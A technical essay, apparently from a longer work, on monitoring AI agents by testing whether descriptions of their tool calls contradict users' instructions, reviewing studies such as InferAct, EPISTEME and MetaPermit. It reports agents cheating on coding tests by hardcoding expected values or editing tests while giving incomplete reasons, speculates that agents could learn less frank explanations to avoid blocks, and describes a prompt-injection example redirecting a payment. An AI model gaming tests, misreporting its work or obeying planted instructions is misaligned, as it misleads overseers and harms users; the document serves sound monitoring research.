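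Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Vranas thinks people's intuitions about Ross's inference conflict and can't be reconciled. He explains the conflict by distinguishing a weaker and a stronger kind of validity. The inference is valid only in the weaker sense.

A checker can avoid the problem if its developer keeps track of which violations each statement covers. Let V(A) be the set of situations in which compliance statement A is false. If A entails B, then

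V(B) ⊆ V(A)

An agent that breaks the derived instruction B also breaks the original A, but it can break A without breaking B. For example, an agent that burns the letter breaks "The agent posts the letter" but satisfies "The agent posts the letter or burns it", so software that stored only the derived version would not detect the violation. Similarly, the derived ban on emailing Reed is sensible, but on its own it would not stop an email to his colleague.

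A rewrite should therefore entail the original compliance condition and follow from it. If it is weaker, the check misses violations, and if it is stronger, the check raises false alarms.

A related puzzle concerns instructions with two parts. In Hansen's version, someone tells a pianist to close the window and play the piano, because the neighbours have complained about the noise. The pianist plays with the window open. It would be absurd to defend this by saying that the order included playing the piano. Software can still split the instruction into two compliance statements to look for violations, since

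V(A and B) = V(A) ∪ V(B)

and the open window contradicts the first half. But if the action entails only the second half, the software should not conclude that the user approved of it.

### What a rewrite can lose

In *Imperatives and logic* (1937), Jørgensen grouped orders with requests and pleas, and considered the differences between them psychological rather than logical. The compliance statement likewise leaves out these differences, so it is the same for "Please don't email Harlow" and "Do not email Harlow under any circumstances". The user's tone should still affect how the software responds to a contradiction, so the record has to store the strength of the instruction separately. *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic* (2011) cites a more general warning from the logician Belnap, who used the term "declarative fallacy" for the tendency to reduce all of logic to relations between declarative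 sentences.

Rewriting a command as a statement can easily change its scope by accident. "Don't email anyone at Harlow" covers J. Reed's personal address, at least on a natural reading, but "The agent sends no email to Harlow Ltd" might not. If the user wrote, "Don't email anyone at Harlow, except Reed about parking," and the rewrite drops the exception, an email to Reed about parking will contradict the premise even though the user allowed it.

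The statement also leaves out the agent's reason for acting. Vranas discusses a person who leaves a room because he wants to, without hearing the order to get out. He has satisfied the order, though one might hesitate to say that he obeyed it. In the same way, an agent told not to email Harlow will pass the check even if it tried to and failed only because the mail server was down.

### How well models handle "must" and "may"

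A program could rewrite the command using fixed rules or a language model. Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, tried both approaches on a similar task, turning questions from the 2016 US presidential debates and online comments about them into the statements they implied. They scored each output by how closely its wording matched a human version. Their 94 hand-written rules scored 54.5 and their better neural model 41.5, while the unchanged questions scored 47.5. The neural model was trained on only 565 examples, so its score is weak evidence about how current language models would perform.

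Their work also shows that the right statement depends on its purpose. In a debate, "Look at how unethical the meat production industry is" asserts that the industry is unethical. Treated as an instruction, the same sentence would need a compliance statement about someone looking.

A language model that rewrites instructions has to tell obligations from permissions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this ability by asking five models whether one sentence followed from another. The models could answer only "entailment" or "non-entailment", so the test did not measure whether they could recognise contradictions. The table gives the share of questions that three of the models answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt.

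| Inference | Expected answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" to "may" | Follows | 57% | 82% | 68% |
| "Not permitted to" to "must not" | Follows | 72% | 85% | 67% |
| "May" to "must" | Does not follow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Allowed not to" to "must not" | Does not follow | 100% | 70% | 67% |
| "Must A" to "must A or B" | Does not follow | 40% | 10% | 68% |

These models never mistook a permission for a requirement. Llama and Phi-4 treated "allowed not to" as "must not" in about a third of cases, and a rewriter that did this would turn an optional step into a forbidden one. GPT-4o answered every "not permitted to" question correctly when the sentences agreed with common sense, but only 45% when they went against it. Users sometimes give unusual instructions for good reasons, so this error could matter in practice.

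The low scores in the first row are partly due to the benchmark's wording. One of its five phrasings for permission was "can choose to", and GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health". Many people would give the same answer. The last row is Ross's paradox, for which Ozeki and colleagues counted the intuitive answer as correct rather than the one standard deontic logic gives. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

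Models can also rely too much on the modal word itself. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday situations that carried no real obligation and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classed 2% of the original sentences as expressing an obligation, compared with 98% of the altered ones and 98% of sentences with a negated form such as "must not". In a separate comparison on a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the altered everyday sentences 3.33 on average and GPT-4o rated them 4.90.

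The main prompt asked whether each sentence was "deontic", which arguably describes any sentence containing "must". But the effect persisted when the researchers asked directly about obligation. GPT-4o also recognised only 6% of the sentences that described duties without a modal word. An extractor with this bias might store "You should try the new café" as an order and overlook "Harlow is off limits for now".

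Researchers worked on a similar problem in contracts before large language models were common. Park and colleagues describe a 2018 system that used a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads text in order, to detect obligations and prohibitions. Later systems used BERT to classify clauses in contracts and regulations. Such a classifier could help sort instructions before they are rewritten as statements, but it does not compare a clause with anyone's conduct.

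Removing "must" from the premise may itself make a model less accurate. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a rule and four cards, and asked which cards to turn over to check for violations. For "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the correct cards are "blood" and "no gloves". Every model did better on rules with words such as "must" and "must not" than on descriptive rules. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, scored 100% on the first kind and 70% on the second.

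However, the descriptive rules paired letters and numbers arbitrarily, while the others described familiar situations, so the gap may have little to do with the word "must". The finding is also more relevant to a language-model judge, which can read the user's instruction as written.

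## Describing the agent's action as a hypothesis

The other half of the pair is the agent's action, which reaches the software as a tool call. Wednesday's email might look like this:

`send_email(to="j.reed@harlow.example", subject="Quote", attachments=["hq_v4.pdf"])`

(This call and the other Harlow examples below are invented.) The call has the same problem as the user's instruction because it is also a command. The model instructs the software to send an email, and the software may send it, reject the call or fail partway. The software has to turn the call into an action description, a sentence stating what the call did or would do, before a classifier can judge it.

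If a developer skips this step, there is little reason to trust the result. An NLI classifier returns three probabilities for any text, but a raw call looks nothing like the ordinary sentences in its training data. The meaning of a call also depends on documentation that the classifier is not given. For example, `mode=2` might mean "save as a draft", in which case no email is sent. No published study seems to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on raw calls.

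*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the labels "entailment" and "contradiction" directly to agents' actions, but gives them different meanings. It compares what an agent does in two separate runs of the same task. Two tool calls are labelled entailment if they are functionally equivalent, and contradiction if they are incompatible, as when the same tool receives different arguments that lead to different outcomes. These definitions work for measuring consistency, but by the ordinary definition "The agent emails Reed" does not contradict "The agent emails Dana", because an agent can do both.

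### How much detail to include

Sending the same email can be described as calling `send_email`, emailing j.reed@harlow.example, or sending the quote to the client. The table gives the right label for each description against three possible instructions. For simplicity, we assume that every sentence in the table also ends with "before the user signs off on the quote".

| Compliance statement | "The agent called `send_email`" | "The agent emailed j.reed@harlow.example" | "The agent sent the quote to the client" |
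|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends no email. | Contradiction | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd. | Neutral | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The agent does not send the quote to the client. | Neutral | Neutral | Contradiction |

The entry in the middle cell depends on the assumption that a typical reader would take the address to belong to someone at Harlow Ltd. The last description omits the company's name and the use of email, although it sounds the most informative. It would also fit a quote sent by post to a different client.

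The remedy is to combine them: "The agent sends an email with the quote attached to J. Reed at Harlow Ltd, the client." This contradicts all three statements, and the definitions guarantee that true detail of this kind never removes a contradiction. Write [x] for the set of situations in which sentence x is true. If a detailed description h′ entails a vaguer one h, then

[h′] ⊆ [h]

so if the premise p shares no situation with h, it shares none with h′ either:

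[p] ∩ [h] = ∅ implies [p] ∩ [h′] = ∅

Extra detail can therefore turn a neutral label into a contradiction, but it cannot turn a contradiction into a neutral label. A real classifier may not follow this rule, and it may overlook a clause in a long sentence. A developer could write several short descriptions and check each one, as long as each keeps related details together. For example, "The agent sends an email" and "J. Reed receives a document" do not together establish a violation of the Harlow instruction.

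The added detail also has to be accurate. If the address book still lists Reed at Harlow a year after he left, a fuller description will produce a false alarm that the address alone might not have caused.

### Filling in a template

The simplest way to describe an action is with a template that the developer writes once for each tool, such as "The agent sends an email to {to} with {attachments} attached." The template preserves the arguments exactly and always produces the same sentence for the same call. It omits any information outside the call, including who Reed is and what `hq_v4.pdf` contains.

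A template is wrong whenever the developer has misunderstood the tool, for example by writing "sends" for a function that only queues a draft. Copying free text into the template is also risky. If the agent has written "Approved by the user" in the subject line, the hypothesis will contain an approval the user never gave. Leaving such fields out or clearly marking them as the agent's words is safer.

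Templates work worst for general-purpose tools. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, with a system that turns recurring desktop jobs into programs. Before each step that changes the computer's state, such as a click or a shell command, a verifier model decides whether the step should run now. It receives the task, the step's code, a screenshot of the current screen, a list of earlier steps and an explanation in plain language.

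The software takes that explanation from the comments in the program. If it finds none, it restates the code, as in "press ctrl+q" or "run a shell command on the VM". On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the programs made with GPT-5.6 Terra had so few comments that 99.9% of the checked steps had only a literal restatement.

The hypothesis "Press ctrl+q" is accurate, but it doesn't give the verifier enough information to distinguish a mistake from a sensible step. The shortcut closes an application, which looks destructive unless the verifier is told that a later step has to edit the application's file on disk.

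### Asking a model for a summary

Suh and colleagues filled in the missing explanations by having another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each whole program and write a comment for every checked step that lacked one. It added 4,321 comments to 673 of 674 programs from OSWorld and a set of scientific desktop tasks. Each comment had to begin by stating the action and its target, using the code's wording, and then explain why the program took the step at that point. It could not rename the target or claim anything the program had not established, such as that a file was already saved.

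The comments gave the verifier a reason for steps that look wrong in isolation. How much this improved its decisions is unclear, because Suh and colleagues measured its error rates with both the comments and some changes to its instructions in place. Under those conditions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting, but it passed 17 of the 24 steps it should have blocked. Qwen3.8-27B passed only 6 of the 24 but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. The verifier was also checking whether steps still suited the state of the computer, not whether they broke a user's instruction.

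The rules for the comments are still a good model for action descriptions, except that the hypothesis should leave out the action's purpose unless the user's instruction is about purposes. A stated purpose can make a forbidden action seem acceptable. Under one change to its instructions, the verifier should not block an action just for closing an application if the explanation gives a task-related reason, unless unsaved work would be lost. That is sensible for Ctrl+Q, but an email to Harlow breaks the user's instruction however good the reason for sending it.

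A model-written summary can draw on context that a template lacks. If the agent opened `hq_v4.pdf` earlier, the model can identify the file as the quote in its summary. But the model may also leave out a detail that seems minor, or fill a gap with a guess. For example, "The agent follows up with the client" would be a true and natural summary of Wednesday's email, but it is neutral towards the Harlow instruction because it mentions neither Harlow nor an email.

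### Using the agent's own account

Many agents already explain what they are doing, so a developer could use the explanation as the hypothesis without extra work. The explanation comes from the system that chose the action, and it may reveal a plan that the call does not. But it is wrong whenever the agent is mistaken about what it did. Suh and colleagues describe agents that report clicking a button when the click missed, or entering a value in one spreadsheet cell when they had edited another.

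When completed runs were judged, separate models described each change on the screen without seeing the task, the code or the agent's stated intent. A model told that the agent meant to save a file may fail to distinguish a file that was saved from one the agent only believes it saved.

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents disclose. Their software runs a shell command only after the agent declares the type of action, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and gives a reason. It then compares the files before and after the command. They ran two models on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests conflict with the specification, so an agent can pass the tests only by cheating.

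The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and in 44 of those they admitted it in their stated reasons. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a hardcoded table of the expected values to pass the tests. However, the findings had no consequences for the agents during the runs, and an agent that had learned that frank reasons get its actions blocked might write less frank ones.

The other five runs show that an account can be true but useless as a hypothesis. In three of them, the agent edited a test, but the reason it gave only described the problem, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." If the user had forbidden changes to the tests, the premise would be "The agent changes no test file." The agent's sentence is neutral towards that premise because it does not mention an edit. Human raters decided whether each reason disclosed the cheating, so the 44 cases do not show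 that an NLI classifier would have recognised the admissions.

A developer who relies on the agent's account therefore needs to check it against another source. For example, *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that compares an agent's claims with records of its tool calls.

### Recording what changed

The remaining source is the environment. Software can save the state of a folder, calendar or database before an action and compare it with the state afterwards, which shows what changed regardless of what the agent wrote. As Bobadilla and colleagues point out, a command to delete a file changes nothing if the file does not exist, while a Python script can change files without containing any word that suggests it does.

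A record of changes omits any effect outside the locations being monitored. Bobadilla and colleagues confined their agents to one folder and cut off the network, so every lasting effect could be observed. Sending an email leaves no trace in a project folder, so the software would have to read the mail server's log instead. Reading a confidential file may change nothing, in which case a record of changes would omit it.

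The record also omits what a change means. In *EPISTEME*, the file comparison contradicted the agent's declared type in only 3 of the 49 cheating runs, and the agent had admitted the cheating in all three. Most of the cheating consisted of ordinary-looking code edits, which the agents made with an editing tool that did not prompt for a type. The record showed that the code had changed, but a reader still had to recognize that the new code was written to fit a faulty test.

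Records can also be out of date. One judge that Suh and colleagues used to assess completed runs inspected saved files and other stored data. A human annotator reviewed 19 runs that this judge had marked as failures and agreed on 16. In two of the three false alarms, the judge had read old values from files that the application had not yet updated. Another judge, which worked mainly from screenshots, located none of the six errors in the sample that occurred inside a script.

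A list of changed files, like a tool call, isn't a sentence, so a template or a model still has to put it into words. For most tools, it is probably best to use a template to describe the action and its target, and to add names and file contents from trusted records. The agent's own account can then serve as an additional hypothesis. An account that contradicts the premise warrants an alert, but a harmless account should not cancel an alert triggered by the template's description.

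### InferAct: describing what the agent seems to be trying to do

A long run may contain dozens of searches and clicks that mean little on their own. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) addresses this with InferAct, a method that infers the agent's goal from its behaviour. InferAct runs only when the agent attempts an action marked in advance as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now".

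A language model first reads the agent's actions and their results, which together form the sequence S. Without seeing the user's request, it guesses which instruction the agent is following:

T′ = LLM(Pᵢ, S)

Here Pᵢ is the prompt for this step. A second prompt, P_c, supplies the user's real task T* and asks whether completing T′ would also fulfil it:

Y_c = LLM(P_c, S, T*, T′)

The answer is true or false. The test runs in one direction only, because buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying any vanity bench does not fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs. A false answer may mean that the agent is only halfway through, so where a critical action can occur mid-task, InferAct uses a third prompt to check whether the agent is making progress towards T*. If that answer is also false, InferAct alerts the user.

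This swaps the premise and hypothesis used so far. The description of the agent's behaviour becomes the premise, the user's request becomes the hypothesis, and the test flags a problem when the premise does not entail the hypothesis. This works better for requests that an action can fulfil, such as buying something, than for standing prohibitions.

In one example, the user asked for white blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches and costing under $90. The agent was about to buy shades that the seller could cut to size. When asked directly whether the agent had done well, a model approved the purchase because the shades could be made to fit. InferAct inferred that the agent was looking for a white blackout shade "that can be custom cut to size", costing under $30, and concluded that this did not fulfil the request. The model had invented the $30 limit. The error did no harm here, but an invented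 detail in a hypothesis could easily produce the wrong label.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 300 online shopping tasks (WebShop), 300 Wikipedia-based questions (HotPotQA) and 134 simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). The critical actions were buying in WebShop, giving a final answer in HotPotQA, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object or finishing the task in ALFWorld. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the agent and tried four models as the detector.

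The five baselines were judging the run directly, taking a majority vote over five such judgments, using the probability the detector assigned to the answer "false", using the uncertainty in that probability, and rating each step and multiplying the ratings. InferAct had two versions, one that answered true or false and one that used the probability of each answer with a tuned threshold. The table compares the better version with the best baseline in each case. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a detector identifies bad runs and good ones, and 1 is perfect.

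| Detector | Shopping: InferAct / best baseline | Questions: InferAct / best baseline | Household: InferAct / best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.570 / 0.540 | 0.657 / 0.624 | 0.719 / 0.749 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.544 / 0.489 | 0.590 / 0.561 | 0.779 / 0.743 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.619 / 0.487 | 0.599 / 0.569 | 0.827 / 0.767 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.549 / 0.506 | 0.593 / 0.520 | 0.710 / 0.690 |

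InferAct led in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though often by a small margin, and every method scored low on shopping. With Llama 3 70B, the true-or-false version missed none of the wrong purchases under $60 and 13% of those over $60, whereas direct judgment missed 92% of those over $60. But it achieved this partly by issuing alerts very often. Its results imply that about 72% of its shopping alerts were correct, while an alert on every purchase would have been correct 67% of the time, because the agent got 182 of its 272 finished purchases wrong.

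Alerts were still useful when someone acted on them. GPT-4 Turbo played the user and gave written feedback on at most half of the tasks. Over three rounds of this, the agent's success rate in shopping rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Without the limit on feedback, it rose to 57.0%.

Inferring the goal seems to help more than explaining each step. When Fang and colleagues had the step-by-step baseline state the intent of every step before rating it, its shopping score fell slightly, from 0.487 to 0.464.

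The same abstraction can hide a violation. A model that infers a goal looks for what the actions have in common, and a harmful detail is often one the goal did not require. For household tasks, Fang and colleagues prompted the model to write "drawer" instead of "drawer 1". If the user had said, "Leave drawer 2 alone," the inferred task would not show whether the agent had used drawer 2. In the running example, a model might reasonably infer that the agent was trying to "get the client's approval for the quote", which leaves out the email and Harlow.

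InferAct is partly protected against this because its second prompt includes the full sequence of actions as well as the inferred task. An NLI classifier that received only the inferred task would not be, so inferred intent is better used alongside a literal description of the actions than in place of one.

### Before or after the action

A description written before the call runs is a prediction based on the call's arguments. It may be wrong about whether the call succeeds and may miss other effects, but checking it at this stage means the software can still stop the action. The hypothesis should describe the action as if it had happened. "The agent proposes to email J. Reed at Harlow Ltd" is neutral towards the Harlow instruction, because the agent could propose an email and never send it. This is the same mistake as reporting the user's command instead of stating what would obey it.

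After the call, the software can use the recorded change, which shows whether the email went out at all.

In one mode, the software in *EPISTEME* refuses a command that the agent has declared read-only if the command's text contains an operation that would change something. It can confirm that the declaration was false only after the command has run.

Suh and colleagues argue that checking before each action makes most checks after actions unnecessary, because the verifier will detect a step that didn't have its intended effect when it examines the screen before the next one. Only the last step needs a check afterward. This reasoning doesn't cover a forbidden step that succeeds, since J. Reed already has the quote by the next check. They also note that an email sent through a mail service's programming interface shows nothing on the screen to verify, so it needs a separate safeguard. The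 contradiction check has to run before any action that nobody can undo, even though the description is less certain at that point.

### One step or a whole sequence

Some calls violate an instruction only when taken together. Suppose a user says, "Don't spend more than £200 on hotels," and the agent books rooms at £90, £80 and £70. Each booking is within the limit, but together they cost £240. The software has to keep a running total and state it in the hypothesis: "The agent's hotel bookings cost £240 in total."

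Suppose the user has told the agent not to share the quote. The agent copies the figures from the quote into `notes.docx`, and an hour later it emails `notes.docx` to J. Reed. Copying the figures shares nothing, and a template would describe the email as sending some notes. Unless the software has recorded where the file's contents came from, the description won't show that the email shares the quote.

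Suh and colleagues had one of their judges check completed runs for steps that each seem plausible but are incoherent or destructive in combination. One example is saving a file and then closing the application before the save finishes.

Describing the whole run would in principle include every step, but in one study, agents' runs on a set of long desktop tasks averaged 158 steps. A one- or two-sentence summary of a run that long would leave out most of it, much as compaction drops a user's constraints. It is more practical to describe each call separately, along with any relevant totals and file histories, and to summarize the whole run only for critical actions such as a purchase or an email to someone outside the company.

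## Reading the three labels as a verdict on the action

Contradiction roughly means that the action violated the instruction, but entailment doesn't mean "obeyed" and neutral doesn't mean "irrelevant". Suppose a user writes, "Book a flight to Oslo," and the agent books the 9:05. (This example and the others below about flights, hotels and Harlow are invented, and their labels follow from the definitions.) The premise is the compliance statement, "The agent books a flight to Oslo." The hypothesis is "The agent books the 9:05 flight to Oslo." The right label is neutral, because someone who knows only that the agent booked a flight to Oslo can't tell which one it booked. An action that does exactly what the user asked can therefore get the same label as an unrelated action, such as emailing Dana.

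Most actions that follow an instruction have this problem, since the instruction is usually less specific than the action. The user doesn't mention the time, the airline or the seat, so the agent has to choose them.

Swapping the two sentences so that the action is the premise solves this. Anyone who accepts that the agent booked the 9:05 flight to Oslo would accept that it booked a flight to Oslo, so the label is entailment.

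### What neutral and entailment can hide

If the premise is the instruction "The agent books a flight to Oslo," the neutral label covers obedient actions such as booking the 9:05 flight, unrelated ones such as emailing Dana, and unrequested ones such as ordering a desk lamp on the user's card. The user would probably object to the lamp, but the premise neither implies nor rules out the purchase. A contradiction check can't detect an agent exceeding its task unless the user has given an instruction about that, such as "Don't buy anything I haven't asked for."

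Entailment from the instruction to the action description is even more misleading, because the label appears when the description is vaguer than the instruction. The instruction "The agent books a flight to Oslo" entails the description "The agent books a flight", but that description would also be true if the agent had booked a flight to Rome, so the label is no evidence of obedience. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) compares models' explanations with reference meanings by running a classifier in both directions and using the higher entailment probability. That makes sense when either text may be wordier than the other, but in a check on an agent, it would count "The agent books a flight" as obedience.

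A single action can never show that the agent has obeyed a prohibition. "The agent sends an email to Dana at Dunmore" is neutral towards the Harlow instruction in both directions, because the agent might also have emailed J. Reed. To entail the compliance statement, a description would have to cover the whole period, as in "The only email that the agent sent before the sign-off went to Dana at Dunmore."

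If the agent never books the flight, there is no tool call to test, so once the deadline passes, the software has to supply the hypothesis "The agent has booked no flight to Oslo."

By the strict definition, booking a flight to Bergen is neutral towards the Oslo instruction, since an agent can book both. A classifier might still label it a contradiction, because annotators of photo captions assumed that both sentences described the same event. That would be useful here, as the user probably wanted only one trip. Naming the trip in both sentences is a more reliable way to get the same result, as in "The flight that the agent books for Thursday's meeting goes to Oslo." A statement that the agent books no flight except to Oslo would also catch the mistake, but would raise a false alarm the next time the user wanted to go somewhere else.

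### Contradiction is symmetric, but classifiers may not be

In terms of the sets of situations [p] and [h] that make the premise and the hypothesis true, a contradiction means that the two do not overlap:

[p] ∩ [h] = ∅

The order of the sets makes no difference, so if p contradicts h, then h contradicts p. Entailment requires one set to lie inside the other:

[p] ⊆ [h]

This holds in both directions only if the sets are identical. Whenever the agent books the 9:05 to Oslo, it books a flight to Oslo, but it could also book a different flight there.

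Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, reach the same result from propositional logic. If P being true makes H false, then H being true makes P false. They also treat neutral pairs as staying neutral when swapped, but concede that some do not. The Oslo pair is one of these exceptions. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses a safer rule. A contradiction stays a contradiction when swapped, and any other swapped pair is labeled "non-contradicted".

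The symmetry is exact only in strict logic. NLI labels allow for exceptions, so a hypothesis can be very unlikely given a premise even when the premise is likely given the hypothesis. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket almost certainly won't win the jackpot, but someone who wins the jackpot certainly bought a ticket. Such pairs are probably rare among instructions and actions.

Classifiers depart from symmetry much more often. Wang, Sun and Xing swapped the sentences in a test set and ran six models from before BERT. Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell by between 5 and 18 percentage points, depending on the model. BERT did not solve the problem. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, ran it in both directions on 100,000 pairs of photo captions. Where it found a contradiction in at least one direction, it failed to find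 one in the other about 60% of the time. The researchers had drawn the captions at random from the same topics, so it was often unclear whether both described one event, and the rate might be lower on clearer pairs. Adding swapped pairs to the training greatly reduced the inconsistency. For this they used a penalty that grows as the two contradiction probabilities, c(P,H) and c(H,P), move apart:

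L = |log c(P,H) − log c(H,P)|

Li and colleagues also tested the rule behind adding detail to action descriptions. The rule is that if a sentence entails a vaguer one, it also contradicts everything the vaguer one contradicts. A BERT model that scored about 90% on SNLI broke the rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied.

Large language models can break even simpler rules, though rarely. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models recognise that a mathematical sentence entails itself, and found 3 errors in 2,312 pairs.

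When the action is the premise and the instruction is the hypothesis, the classifier has to recognize that a narrower term entails a broader one, as "the 9:05 flight to Oslo" entails "a flight to Oslo". *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) reports that language models sometimes fail at this even with "man" and "person". If the software misses the entailment, it will treat the flight as unbooked and might remind the agent to book another.

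For prohibitions, the reversed direction may also cause more false alarms. Crowd workers were given the premise and often wrote a contradicting hypothesis by adding words such as "no" and "nobody". Reversing the pair makes "The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd" the hypothesis. No published test seems to have measured the effect on compliance statements.

### An algorithm that uses both directions

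Let *s* be the compliance statement of an instruction in force and *a* the description of an action. The software runs the classifier twice and keeps three numbers:

c₁ = p(contradiction), with *s* as premise and *a* as hypothesis

c₂ = p(contradiction), with *a* as premise and *s* as hypothesis

e = p(entailment), with *a* as premise and *s* as hypothesis

It then applies these steps, where τ_c and τ_e are thresholds that the developer has chosen:

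1. If (c₁ + c₂)/2 ≥ τ_c, treat the action as a likely violation. If it has not run yet, hold it and ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if a single action can fulfil the instruction and e ≥ τ_e, mark the instruction as fulfilled once the action has succeeded.
3. Otherwise, record no verdict and let the action go ahead.
4. If a deadline passes and the instruction is still unfulfilled, check the records for a missed action. If there is none, tell the user.

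The table gives the right labels for three kinds of instruction: a prohibition (don't email Harlow before the sign-off), a one-off requirement (book a flight to Oslo), and a repeated requirement (copy Dana into every email to the client). All the Harlow and Dunmore emails in the table precede the sign-off.

| Instruction | What the agent did | Instruction as premise | Action as premise | Verdict |
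|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Emailed J. Reed at Harlow | Contradiction | Contradiction | Violated |
| Prohibition | Emailed Dana at Dunmore | Neutral | Neutral | None |
| One-off requirement | Booked the 9:05 to Oslo | Neutral | Entailment | Fulfilled |
| One-off requirement | Searched for flights to Oslo | Neutral | Neutral | None |
| One-off requirement | "Booked a flight" | Entailment | Neutral | None; the description is too vague |
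| One-off requirement | Had booked no flight to Oslo by the deadline | Contradiction | Contradiction | Violated |
| Repeated requirement | Emailed the client without copying in Dana | Contradiction | Contradiction | Violated |
| Repeated requirement | Emailed the client and copied in Dana | Neutral | Neutral | None |

"None" means that the action gives no reason to stop. It doesn't mean that the user would approve.

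Averaging c₁ and c₂ is a compromise between using the higher score and using the lower one. The higher score would catch violations that the classifier detects in only one direction, but it would also include every false alarm from either direction. The lower score would have the opposite effect. Given how often BERT gave inconsistent results, this choice could matter as much as the threshold.

### A different meaning of "contradiction"

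Abichandani and colleagues provide evidence that a language model can label pairs of tool calls consistently, but they compared separate runs, where the labels have different meanings. They scored each pair of actions as 0 if the actions entailed each other, 1 if they contradicted each other in either direction, and 0.5 otherwise. To check GPT-4.1's labels, they sorted 2,640 pairs of tool calls with a program and compared the results.

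| Pair of calls | Number | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever used the neutral label. In effect, "contradiction" meant "not the same action", even though the paper defines it in terms of incompatible actions. In one of the paper's examples, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first. The actions at each of the first two steps count as contradictions, although both runs end with the same bookings.

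This labelling would work badly as a test of obedience because it would flag nearly every intermediate step as a violation. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Oslo has to search for flights first, and the software would flag the search because it uses a different tool from booking.

The study also found that, on a sample of action pairs, four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 between 95.0% and 98.0% of the time, but DeBERTa-v3-large, a conventional NLI classifier, agreed only 41.6% of the time. Abichandani and colleagues suggest that such classifiers may not reliably recognise when structured tool calls are equivalent. If so, that is another reason to turn calls into sentences first. But some of the disagreement could also come from the classifier applying the ordinary definition, by which calls to two different tools are usually neutral. The agreement figure alone doesn't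 show how much each explanation contributes.

### Labels for how an action serves a request

A developer can use different labels to distinguish the actions that the neutral label groups together. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow each tool call, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or email. A language model labels the tool as direct if it carries out the user's main request, prerequisite if the request can't be carried out without it, supporting if it is helpful but not essential, and misaligned if it is irrelevant.

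Applied to "Book a flight to Oslo", these definitions separate actions that NLI cannot:

| Action | NLI, instruction as premise | NLI, action as premise | MetaPermit's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the 9:05 to Oslo | Neutral | Entailment | Direct |
| Searches for flights to Oslo | Neutral | Neutral | Prerequisite |
| Checks the weather in Oslo | Neutral | Neutral | Supporting |
| Orders a desk lamp | Neutral | Neutral | Misaligned |

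The model also labels the call's arguments as aligned or misaligned with the request. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, and an attacker, Eve, has planted a note in the transaction history telling the agent to pay her instead. Sending money is labeled direct whether it goes to Bob or Eve, but Eve's account is a misaligned argument. Three more labels record whether the user wants any action at all, whether the request is clear, and whether the action is risky.

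The system, not the model, decides whether to allow the call by applying the first matching rule in a fixed list. It denies calls if the user wanted no action, if the request is incomprehensible, or if the tool or its arguments are misaligned. It then denies high-risk calls if the request is ambiguous or the tool is only supporting. It allows the remaining low-risk calls, and high-risk ones if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite. It denies anything else, such as a call with an incomplete set of labels.

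With Qwen3-235B as both the agent and the labelling model, planted instructions succeeded in 26.5% of test cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. However, blocking actions that do not seem to serve the request can evidently block a lot of useful work too. With MetaPermit, the share of user tasks that the agent completed in the same test cases fell from 62.4% to 50.1%, and on one set of shopping tasks it fell from 45.1% to 9.3%.

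The fixed rules made decisions somewhat more stable. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each with another model, MiniMax-M2.7. All five labels stayed the same across every run for only 6% of queries, but the decision stayed the same for 42%, because different labels can lead to the same decision. When they asked the model simply to permit or deny each call, its answer stayed the same for 32%. An NLI classifier should vary much less between runs because it computes its scores directly instead of sampling words, but the variation returns if a language model writes the action description.

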